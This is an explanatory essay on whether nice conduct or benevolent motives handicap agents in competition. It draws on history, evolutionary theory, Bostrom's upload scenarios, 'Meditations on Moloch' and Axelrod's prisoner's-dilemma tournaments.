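# Is Niceness a Handicap in Struggles for Power?

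## What the claim says

The claim is that in a struggle for power, anyone who hesitates to harm rivals, or who spends resources on other people's welfare, tends to lose to someone who does neither. It appears in proverbs ("nice guys finish last"), advice to rulers, popular accounts of evolution and, recently, arguments about artificial intelligence. The reasoning, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) summarizes it in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, is that power wins competitions, and power is not the same thing as goodness. The hardest problem, in his view, is a competitor with "locust-like" values that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as it can.

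Roman history seems to support the claim that niceness is a handicap in struggles for power. After beating Pompey at Pharsalus in 48 BC, Julius Caesar pardoned many of the senators who had fought against him, including Brutus and Cassius. Four years later those two led the conspiracy that killed him. In 43 BC his heir Octavian instead joined Mark Antony and Lepidus in publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and Cicero died in that purge. Octavian went on to defeat Antony, ruled the empire as Augustus for four decades and died in old age.

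The history of Caesar and Octavian doesn't establish that Caesar died because he was merciful, or that Octavian became Augustus because he was not. Caesar had started the civil war himself, so he was hardly a gentle man defeated by harsher ones. Octavian pardoned many opponents once he had won, and nobody knows how he would have fared if he had been more merciful. Testing the claim, on this case or any other, first requires fixed definitions of "nice" and "lose".

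### Conduct and motives

Nice conduct means never being the first to harm, cheat or exploit another party. It allows retaliation, so a state that never invades anyone but fights back hard when a neighbour invades it has behaved nicely. Nice conduct is different from benevolent motives, which a person has if they care about the welfare of others for its own sake, however they act as a result.

Nice conduct and benevolent motives don't always go together. A deputy minister who wants his superior's job and cares for nobody in the building might keep his promises, share credit and spread no rumours because he has worked out that a reputation for reliability is his surest way up. A colleague who went into politics to keep rural clinics open might believe that a rival will close them, and leak his private letters before he has done anything to her.

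The claim that nice conduct is a handicap is separate from the claim that kindness is, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If people who leak letters rise faster than people who keep promises, nice conduct is a handicap. Kindness may still not be, since kind people can leak letters too.

A ruthless person is willing to harm, deceive or exploit others whenever that advances his own position. Ruthlessness is a disposition, so it may not show for years. A deputy minister may be ruthless, for example, but his colleagues will find out only when he can gain by betraying them.

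A trait is a handicap if an agent who has it is less likely to win, or grows more slowly, than an otherwise equal agent without it. Rich, clever, well-connected people who play fair often beat poor and friendless cheats, but fair play could still be a handicap that their other advantages outweigh. Similarly, a list of ruthless people who reached the top does little to show that ruthlessness helps without a count of those who ended up in prison or exile.

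### Gaining, outranking, eliminating

People who say that niceness loses often have different kinds of contest in mind. In some, each party wants as much as it can get, and another party's gain does it no harm. In others, such as an election or a race for promotion, only rank counts, so what matters is relative payoff, which is one's own gain minus the gain of competitors. In a few, the aim is to remove rivals for good. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he ordered the killing of his nineteen brothers so that none of them could ever claim the throne. Eliminating rivals is one way to achieve domination, a position from which one party can impose its will on all the others. Unlike losers in the other contests, an eliminated rival has no later chance to take revenge or return a favour.

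The same offer can look good or bad depending on the contest. Suppose two neighbouring lords could build a bridge together, and the tolls would bring the first lord 3 units a year and the second 5. If the first lord wants income, he accepts. If he wants above all to be the richer of the two, he refuses. If he expects a war, he considers how many soldiers the second lord will hire with the extra 2 units.

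Greek moralists used one word, *pleonexia*, usually translated "greed", for all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* explains that the greedy man wants more than he has, more than his neighbour has, more than his due, and in the end everything there is. Much of the confusion about niceness comes from failing to separate these desires, so that people mistake a point about rank or elimination for one about getting on in life.

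### Selection

Some versions of the claim concern a single fight. Others concern what happens to a whole population over time, and these rest on selection: change in a population because some heritable variants are copied or survive more than others. The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals differ in form or behaviour.
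- Differential success: individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how well they do.

As long as all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he explicitly allowed for cultural as well as genetic inheritance.

Selection also doesn't require scarcity or fighting. Lewontin's example is a pair of bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 25, after ten hours the faster strain has doubled 30 times and the slower 24 times. A flask that started with equal numbers of each now holds 64 of the faster strain for every one of the slower, although no bacterium has harmed another. Similarly, a benevolent person who gives away part of what he could have reinvested may end up with a smaller share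 of the total even if nobody attacks him.

Genes are the standard example of something that meets the three conditions. Customs meet them when children learn from their parents, or when villages imitate a richer village. Firms differ in how they treat staff and suppliers, some go bankrupt, and the survivors' branches and imitators keep up the survivors' habits. Heredity is weaker in firms, because a new manager can change a firm's habits in a month. Copied software has nearly perfect heredity. This is one reason for the worry, described in the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), that competition among AI systems would remove any values that do not help them multiply. A war between two generals is selection only if somebody later copies the winner. Lewontin warned that, for units other than the individual organism, theory had gone far beyond the direct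 evidence.

Which traits selection favors also depends on the environment. Lewontin reports experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. When a chemical that slows copying was present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage. There is no reason to expect niceness to be different, so anyone who claims it is a handicap should specify the environment.

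### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest surroundings in which nice conduct loses are those of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Plus, a mathematics magazine, finds the same structure in any bargain: each side would like something for nothing, and each fears giving something for nothing. With the usual numbers, player A's points come first in each cell:

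| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B can reason in the same way, so two sensible players end with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

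In a single round there is no earlier defection to answer, so any defection is a first strike and a nice player has to cooperate. Cooperating always earns fewer points than defecting would have. Defecting is also better for a player who cares only about rank, because a defector either ties or finishes 5 points ahead, while a cooperator either ties or finishes 5 points behind.

Suppose A is benevolent and values B's points exactly as much as her own. She then adds the two numbers in each cell. If B cooperates, the total is 6 if she cooperates and 5 if she defects. If B defects, the totals are 5 and 2, so she cooperates in either case. This is rational given what she wants, but against an ordinary defector she scores 0 while he scores 5.

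The game can also model selection. Suppose a share *p* of a large population cooperates, pairs meet at random for one round, and higher scores bring more offspring or imitators. A cooperator averages 3*p*, and a defector averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The defector's lead is *p* + 1, which is always positive, so defectors spread from any starting mixture. As they take over, the population's average score falls toward 1, compared with 3 when everyone cooperates.

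This arithmetic is correct, but people can dispute how many real struggles have these payoffs, random partners and no second meeting. As Plus points out, even selfish players can come to cooperate if they meet again and remember past meetings.

### Thrasymachus, Machiavelli, Huxley and Kropotkin

The claim is far older than game theory. In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, it is made by Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric. He says that shepherds don't fatten sheep for the sheep's good, and that rulers think of their subjects in much the same way. He argues that the just man comes off worse everywhere. He gets the smaller share when a partnership breaks up, and he pays more tax on an equal estate. In public office he neglects his own affairs, takes nothing from the treasury and annoys his friends by refusing them favours. Thrasymachus's favourite example is the tyrant.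 People punish and despise a man who robs a temple or a house, but they call a man happy when he seizes a whole city and enslaves its citizens.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speech depends on two assumptions: that wealth and power are the goods that count, and that they are zero-sum, so that one man's having more means another's having less. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If it were true, trying to gain more would be the same as trying to outrank the other person, at least between two people. Even the prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum, since the two players' combined score can be 6, 5 or 2 points.

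In the reply that has lasted best, Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a gang of thieves could achieve anything together if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus admits that it could not, and Plato has Socrates conclude that successful wrongdoers must have kept some justice among themselves. The point is a good one, but it shows only that a gang needs fair dealing among its members, not that it has any reason to be fair to the people it robs.

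Nearly nineteen centuries later, Machiavelli turned the complaint into advice in chapter 15 of *The Prince*. He wrote that people live so differently from how they ought to live that a ruler who attends only to how they ought to live will ruin himself. The Great Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Machiavelli* quotes his conclusion that a ruler must "learn to be able not to be good", but adds that he is not simply recommending vice. A prudent prince leaves his subjects' property and women alone, however much he wants them, and does wrong only when his rule requires it. Machiavelli also argues that a wholly good man comes to ruin because so many of the people around him are not good, which leaves open how he would fare among better people.

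Darwin's theory gave the argument a new basis, and the English biologist T. H. Huxley (1888) put it in its best-known form in *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*. He wrote that, to a moralist, the animal world is on about the level of a gladiators' show, in which the strongest, swiftest and most cunning live to fight another day. Early humans lived in the same way, and those who survived were the toughest and shrewdest, not the best in any other sense. Huxley did not admire this. He called nature non-moral and described society as an attempt to limit the struggle, but he worried that the attempt would fail for lack of food. He imagined an Atlantis in which everyone is perfectly virtuous and the harvest exactly feeds the population. With ten more people to feed, somebody must go short, however good they all are. He thought Britain was already in this position because it had 36 million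 people, gained more than 300,000 a year and grew food for fewer than half of them, so it had to compete for customers with neighbours who were just as peaceable.

The Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin (1902), in *Mutual Aid*, quoted Huxley's passage on gladiators and objected that it described only half of nature. In Siberia, with Darwin's book fresh in his mind, he had looked eagerly for bitter competition between animals of the same species and had seldom found it, even where animals swarmed. He saw them struggle, very often together, against the climate and other species. He concluded that the fittest animals are those that support one another. In his favourite example, an ant with a full crop brings up food for any hungry nestmate that asks, and if it refuses, the others treat it as an enemy.

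Kropotkin conceded that nobody could measure how common mutual aid was compared with conflict, and most of his evidence consists of striking observations rather than counts. He may also have looked for the wrong thing. Lewontin's bacteria never fight, yet one strain still replaces the other, so a naturalist who sees no fighting has not shown that helpers compete successfully. Huxley's picture has the opposite fault of leaving hardly any room for animals that win by helping each other. Kropotkin claimed mutual aid only among animals of the same species, or at least of the same society, and he acknowledged that the ants that feed each other on request also fight terrible wars against ants of other species.

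## The argument that ruthlessness wins

Huxley and Kropotkin disagreed about how often animals fight. The modern argument that niceness is a handicap applies even where, as with Lewontin's bacteria, nobody fights. It has four premises:

1. A ruthless agent can do everything a nice agent can do, and more.
2. Caring for others uses resources that could have paid for growth.
3. Small advantages compound, because others copy the winners or because winners reinvest their gains.
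4. Nothing ends or restrains the competition.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should expect ruthless agents who care about nobody to end up with almost everything. The first premise concerns conduct. A ruthless merchant can keep or break his promises, whichever is more profitable, so it seems he must do at least as well as a merchant who is always honest. The second concerns motives. A merchant who feeds orphans out of her profits has less money for ships, even if she cheats every rival. Either disadvantage would be enough to produce this result, as long as it compounds and nobody stops the competition.

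### A 1 per cent advantage

Suppose that nice and ruthless agents start with equal shares of a population, and that the ruthless ones multiply 1 per cent faster in every generation. After *t* generations there are 1.01^*t* ruthless agents for each nice one:

| Generations | Ruthless agents per nice agent | Nice share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 500 | 145 | 0.7% |
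| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.005% |

Hardly anyone would notice a 1 per cent advantage in a single generation, but after 500 generations, ruthless agents that started out equal in number to the others would outnumber them by about 145 to 1. That would take 12,500 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than a year and a half for software that copied itself once a day. If only one agent in a million is ruthless at first, the process takes longer, but ruthless agents still make up half the population after about 1,400 generations.

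The calculation assumes that the same side always has the advantage. If ruthless agents did 1 per cent better in peacetime and 1 per cent worse in wartime, and peace and war alternated, the odds would hardly change in 500 generations. The calculation also needs Lewontin's condition of heredity, since without it the advantage would not compound.

### Spiegelman's RNA

In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman's group, whose work on resistant RNA Lewontin cited, ran an experiment that shows how much compounding can remove. They put the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new copies. Once the RNA had multiplied, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they did this 74 times. Copying errors kept producing new variants, and those that copied fastest made up a growing share of the samples.

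*Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that by the end, the RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes. It multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor, according to the review *Protein engineering*. Accounts of its length differ. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that it shrank from 4,217 units to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives a drop from 3,300 to 470. The virus needs its genes in nature, for instance to build a protein coat, but in the tube they only made the RNA slower to copy.

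In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala applies this to minds. People tell stories, enjoy company and remain distinct individuals partly because their bodies and surroundings leave them little choice. If technology let them copy, merge or rewrite their minds, those who dropped the traits that no longer helped them compete might displace the rest, as the short RNA displaced the long RNA.

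*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes that Spiegelman's RNA did not copy itself, which weakens the analogy. The experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it, and any variant that lost the sequence the enzyme recognizes left no copies. The stripped-down RNA won because the experimenters provided everything it lacked, and without a protein coat it could not have spread between bacteria on its own. The experiment shows that selection can remove whatever the surroundings don't reward, but not whether real surroundings reward kindness.

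### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described two futures in which competition removes most of what makes life worth living. Both involve "uploads", human minds running as software.

In the first future, uploads find it cheaper to hire specialized programs than to do their own thinking. They start with arithmetic, then hire out their use of language, and finally leave their personal decisions to a program that scans their goals. Some prefer to keep doing these things themselves, as a hobby, but they are less efficient and lose ground. The process could end in a society with enormous wealth and technical skill but no conscious beings to benefit. In the second future, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, art and games no longer give them an advantage, and the agents who multiply fastest do nothing but repetitive work.

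Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. They need not be nice. An upload who loves dancing and swindles everyone she meets is eudaemonic, and she too would lose to a rival who never stops working. The two futures are therefore about the disadvantage of spending resources on anything except growth, and kindness is only one example.

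People today spend plenty on things other than growth and have not died out. Bostrom replies that human beings are out of balance with their surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, partly because children take years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Without limits on copying, their numbers would grow faster than any economy, and average income would fall until most could not afford another copy.

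Bostrom also separates two ways of losing. In one, the eudaemonic agents run out of resources and die out. In the other, they survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. If they grow by 2 per cent a generation and their rivals multiply 1 per cent faster, then after 500 generations they are about 20,000 times as numerous as they were but make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Someone who only wanted a good life for his descendants might be satisfied. Bostrom would still call it a disaster, because the rivals would have used up resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. He also doubts that so small a minority could protect its property for long.

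His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax the efficient agents and subsidize the others rather than ban anyone. A single country could try the same policy, but it would grow more slowly than neighbours that did not, and selection would start again between countries. A singleton would avoid this problem because it has no neighbours. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a very powerful machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced.

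Bostrom argues only that nobody should feel confident of avoiding either future, not that either is likely. He warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and Sotala expects attempts to build a singleton to fail. Bostrom also describes how the less efficient side could survive a war even if no singleton already existed. Unlike plants, agents can form alliances, and if they could bind themselves to an alliance permanently, some eudaemonic agents might bargain for a secure place on the winning side.

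### "Meditations on Moloch"

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the same reasoning to ordinary life in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He uses the name Moloch for competition that makes people give up what they value. Moloch was a god to whom people sacrificed their children, and in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" he stands for everything inhuman in modern civilization.

In one of his examples, a few clever rats settle on an island full of food and spend their time making art. Their descendants multiply until the island can feed no more. From then on, rats that give up art to search for food survive slightly more often, and eventually no artists are left. Another example has 1,000 fish farms on one lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they earn nothing. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm installs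 one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $299 more, the other 999 farms lose $999 between them, and soon other owners copy him.

Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and the spread of farming. Somebody gains an advantage by giving up something valuable, and everyone else has to follow or lose. In the end their relative positions are about the same as before, but the valuable thing is gone. This can happen in two ways. In the rats' case, one kind of animal replaces another, as Bostrom's fast-growing uploads would. In the fish farmers' case, the same people stay in business but change their behaviour. A benevolent farmer can switch off his filter and still care about his neighbours, so nice conduct can disappear while benevolent motives survive.

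According to Alexander, four things have kept this competition from running to completion: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. As an example of physical limits, slave owners in the ancient world often paid slaves or let them buy their freedom, because it is hard to get skilled work from people by whipping them. He fears that technology will weaken the first three and that coordination will not keep up. He hopes for a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to stop the competition, which would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

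The blog essay *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* replies that Alexander leaves out most of what people do about such traps. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everybody hates the rule, but nobody dares to be the first to break it. In the essay's version, a man tells his family over dinner that the rule is absurd. They agree, and they don't kill him because he is family. They tell their friends, and in time the rule collapses. The essay also argues that markets are less ruthless than Alexander suggests, because managers can see a ruinous contest coming. In 2000, for example, the online payment companies behind PayPal and X.com stopped competing and merged because they worried that a crash would finish them both.

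These escapes depend on how many parties are involved. Two firms can merge and a family can keep a secret, but each of a thousand fish farmers has a reason to let the others pay for filters. The reply allows that something like the electric-shock country might exist where rulers control all information, and gives North Korea as an example.

### Objections to the first three premises

Having more options can hurt a ruler in bargaining. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers two countries that agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. Suppose they are fighting over land worth 100 units, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units in a war. The first country can expect 50 units from fighting and the second 30, so both would do better by splitting the land 60 to 40. But the second country may fear that its rival, strengthened by the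 extra land, will come back for the rest, and so it may prefer to fight now. The first country would then expect 10 units less than it would get from the split, because it is free to break its word. A ruthless ruler could avoid this by binding himself, but then he would have fewer options, as a nice ruler does.

Caring for others can also slow an agent's growth very little. If a benevolent agent grows only 0.01 per cent more slowly than her rival, the odds against her after 500 generations are 1.05 to 1, compared with 145 to 1 for a difference of 1 per cent. But they still reach 145 to 1 after about 50,000 generations. She avoids falling behind only if caring doesn't slow her growth at all or brings benefits that make up for the loss. Sometimes it does bring such benefits. For example, an employer who looks after his workers may find that they stay longer and steal less, although he would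 lose that advantage if he replaced them with machines. Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as advertisements of strength, as the peacock's tail does. He doubts it because there may be less wasteful ways to prove strength. Lenders, for example, already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

A successful strategy can also provoke defences against it as it spreads. A swindler does well in a town of trusting people, but once the town is full of swindlers, every buyer weighs the goods and counts the change. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well a type does depends on how common it is. The *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* uses this idea to answer Alexander. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species spreads,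 others adapt to counter it. No species can be best at everything either, because energy spent on one ability is not available for another.

Frequency dependence can completely change the result of the compounding calculation. Suppose that ruthless agents have a 1 per cent advantage when they are very rare, no advantage when they are half the population, and a 1 per cent disadvantage when nearly everyone is ruthless. If they start at half, they are still at half after 500 generations. But frequency dependence preserves a variety of types, and nice agents benefit only if they are among the types that do better as ruthless ones spread. Ruthless agents might keep their advantage until they were 90 per cent of the population, or the types that countered them might be ruthless too.

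### Whether the competition will end

Assadi gives the fullest treatment of the premise that nothing will end or restrain competition. Assadi asks how likely an "evolutionary future" is, meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, and nobody had chosen this for humanity as a whole.

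Three things could prevent such an outcome in future. The first is a world government. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but a burst of growth in one country might change that. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent because it industrialised first, and a similar jump today could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

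Independent powers might instead restrain one another by agreement. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They checked on each other without an outside authority. Agreements between armed states are harder to check. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling a fake.

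The third possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that people can ignore their competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them by sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, on the assumption that one is inevitable if all three safeguards fail:

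P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each step has a 50 per cent chance of failure, the bound is 12.5 per cent. To get it below 5 per cent, someone who thought each safeguard equally likely would have to give each about a 63 per cent chance of existing, even if the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could be higher than the bound, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. It could also be lower if humanity dies out first, which Assadi adjusts for separately.

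The present world seems to count against the assumption behind the formula. It has no world government, but many countries restrict nuclear power, and constitutions and religions last for centuries without obviously making anyone more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. Most people now live well above subsistence, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also currently changes too fast for any way of life to displace the others before conditions change again. Both reasons concern the very long run, so they give little support to the claim that kind people must lose in this century. Assadi also doesn't define an evolutionary future as bad or ruthless. If cooperation is the best way to compete, unrestrained competition could produce a world of cooperators without anyone planning it.

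Competition might also continue but stop shaping values. In the past, values have changed partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems need not age, could store their goals with error correction and could be reset if those goals drifted. Such systems might compete as hard as anyone and still have the same goals a million years later. Bostrom agrees that it may be easy to check whether a copy is exact, but he is less sure that its goals would stay the same afterwards, because learning and new abilities can change them. One safeguard he suggests is for an agent to leave an unchanged copy of itself in charge, with the power to undo any change it dislikes.

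Such safeguards take time and effort, and agents who don't care what their successors want can skip them. A trading house that lets only the founder's trusted relatives run its branches will open fewer branches than a rival that hires anyone competent. If the checking slows growth by 1 per cent a generation, the odds against the careful house reach 145 to 1 after 500 generations, just as they did for nice agents. The careless house also takes a risk, since managers who don't share the founder's aims may break away with their branches. Competition might therefore favour an intermediate degree of control over successors, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to preserve anyone's values.

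## Cooperation between rivals who meet again

A player who defects in a single-round prisoner's dilemma goes unpunished, because the game ends before the other player can respond. Most rivals meet more than once. Two ministers may sit in the same cabinet for ten years, and neighbouring states share a border for centuries. Rivals who expect to meet again can punish a betrayal later. This gives ruthless people a selfish reason to behave well, even without a world government to make them.

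In the 1950s Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to play several rounds of the game. In theory both players should have defected. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) report in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that the players instead seemed to become more cooperative over time. The mathematician John Nash objected that repeated play was a different game, because the players could reward and punish each other.

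Repetition may not help if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume that each round is followed by another with probability *w*, called the shadow of the future, so that neither player ever knows that a round is the last. If *w* is 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average.

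### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries, and the simplest, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit for tat also won.

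Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, which is also what nice conduct means here. In the first tournament, nice programs took the top eight places. Matches lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504, and the best of the others averaged 401. In the second tournament, fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

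The exception near the top was Paul Harrington's program, which tested which opponents it could exploit. It finished eighth. Axelrod then simulated what would happen if programs multiplied in proportion to their scores. Harrington's program spread for about 200 generations, but by then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation it had too. Tit for tat, which did not depend on exploiting other programs, kept growing.

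Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent. It defects only in reply to a defection, so every match ends either level or with tit for tat 5 points behind. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) note in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that the entrants should have known this from earlier research. Tit for tat won the tournaments on its total score. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and a constant defector each play a ten-round match against both of the others. Each tit-for-tat player scores 30 against the other and 9 against the defector, for a total of 39. The defector wins both of its matches but comes last, with 14 points from each and a total of 28.

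Axelrod ran his second tournament only once, and some programs made random moves, so luck could have decided the winner. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code to work on modern computers and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program won most of the others. It behaves much like tit for tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem hostile or random.

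Knight and colleagues also found that the programs were unusually cooperative. They cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves, probably because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that would work well with tit for tat. Axelrod also chose the lengths of the matches as if each move had only a 0.35 per cent chance of being the last, and few politicians can be that sure of meeting a rival again.

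### How long the shadow has to be

In their 1981 paper "The Evolution of Cooperation", Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when tit for tat could survive natural selection. An organism doesn't need foresight to use the strategy, only some way to respond to what its partner did last, so even bacteria might be able to use it.

Suppose everyone in a population plays tit for tat, and a few constant defectors arrive. A match lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points in each round. A defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The newcomers do no better than the residents if:

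3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least one half.

Another newcomer could alternate between defecting and cooperating. Tit for tat copies the other player's previous move, so this newcomer gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Tit for tat keeps him out if the 3/(1 − *w*) it scores against itself is at least as much, which requires *w* to be at least two thirds. Axelrod and Hamilton proved that if neither of these newcomers can do better than tit for tat, no other strategy can either. With the usual payoffs, tit for tat can therefore resist every invader as long as matches last at least three rounds on average.

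Cooperation may collapse when one partner thinks the other will soon be gone. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that this might be why some normally harmless gut bacteria turn dangerous when their host is badly injured. A politician's allies may likewise stop keeping their promises to him once they expect him to lose office.

It is harder for tit for tat to get started among defectors. The following table gives the average total score of the player named on the left when *w* is 0.9:

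| | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 14 | 10 |

A single tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 9 per match while they score 10 against each other, so he dies out. But if several arrive together and a share *p* of their matches is with each other, they average 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), while the defectors, who hardly ever meet them, still average about 10. The newcomers do better once *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Some assortment, the tendency of like to meet like, is enough for this. Relatives who live close together might meet each other that often, as might merchants of the same faith in a foreign port. Defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players in the same way, because they score only 10 when they meet each other.

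These results show that cooperation can last, but not that it must. According to the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be stable when *w* is high enough, as long as each player averages at least the 1 point per round they would get from mutual defection. Constant defection by everyone is one such outcome. Cooperation among tit-for-tat players can also break down. A player who always cooperates scores the same as the rest of the group, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

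The calculations also assume that an injured player can still retaliate. If a defection removes the other player permanently, and the survivor then gets at least 3 points a round alone, defecting scores higher than cooperating, however high *w* was. Mehmed III's brothers, for example, could not retaliate after he had them killed. Reciprocity therefore protects nice players best when a single defection cannot eliminate them.

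### Mistakes

Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns punishing each other until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the two players average 2.25 points a round in the long run, exactly what they would get by choosing each move with a coin toss.

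Generous tit for tat avoids getting stuck in retaliation by sometimes cooperating after a defection. With the usual payoffs and a long match, it can overlook one defection in three without giving the other player a reason to defect. A player who defects once against it gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If he then goes back to cooperating, he has a two in three chance of getting 0 instead of 3 in the next round, an expected loss of 2. If generous tit for tat overlooked defections any more often, he would gain by defecting now and then.

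A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats his last move if it earned him 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned him 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by mistake, he gets 5 and defects again, while his partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. But the strategy exploits unconditional cooperators, because a player who defects against one by accident gets 5 and so keeps defecting. It also does badly against constant defectors, who average 3 points a round against it, as much as its users get from each other. Hilbe and colleagues say that it evolves in many simulations, but only when cooperation brings large benefits and matches are long.

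When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong, tit for tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program, which came tenth, finished ahead of it. The programs cooperated on 65 per cent of their moves instead of 75, and the winner cooperated slightly less than average. But most of the original entrants had no reason to prepare for mistakes, so the result may exaggerate the advantage of cooperating a little less.

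### Larger tournaments

Later researchers have tested far more programs than Axelrod could. In the preprint *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 45,686 tournaments with entrants drawn at random from 195 strategies. They varied the number of entrants and the length of the matches, and in some tournaments they added mistakes or let matches end at random. In tournaments without mistakes and with matches of a set length, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the field. The top places went mostly to programs that Glynatsi, Knight and several colleagues had trained by computer in earlier work. This is not very surprising, since those programs had been trained against the same collection of opponents.

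When matches could end at random, constant defectors took over the top places once the chance of ending after each round reached about 10 per cent (a *w* of 0.9). Axelrod and Hamilton's threshold of two thirds applies to a population in which almost everyone already plays tit for tat. A random selection from 195 strategies contains many that are easy to exploit, and in short matches the others have little time to retaliate. A newcomer might therefore do well by cheating in a city full of trusting strangers, even if he would do badly in a village where everyone remembers who cheated.

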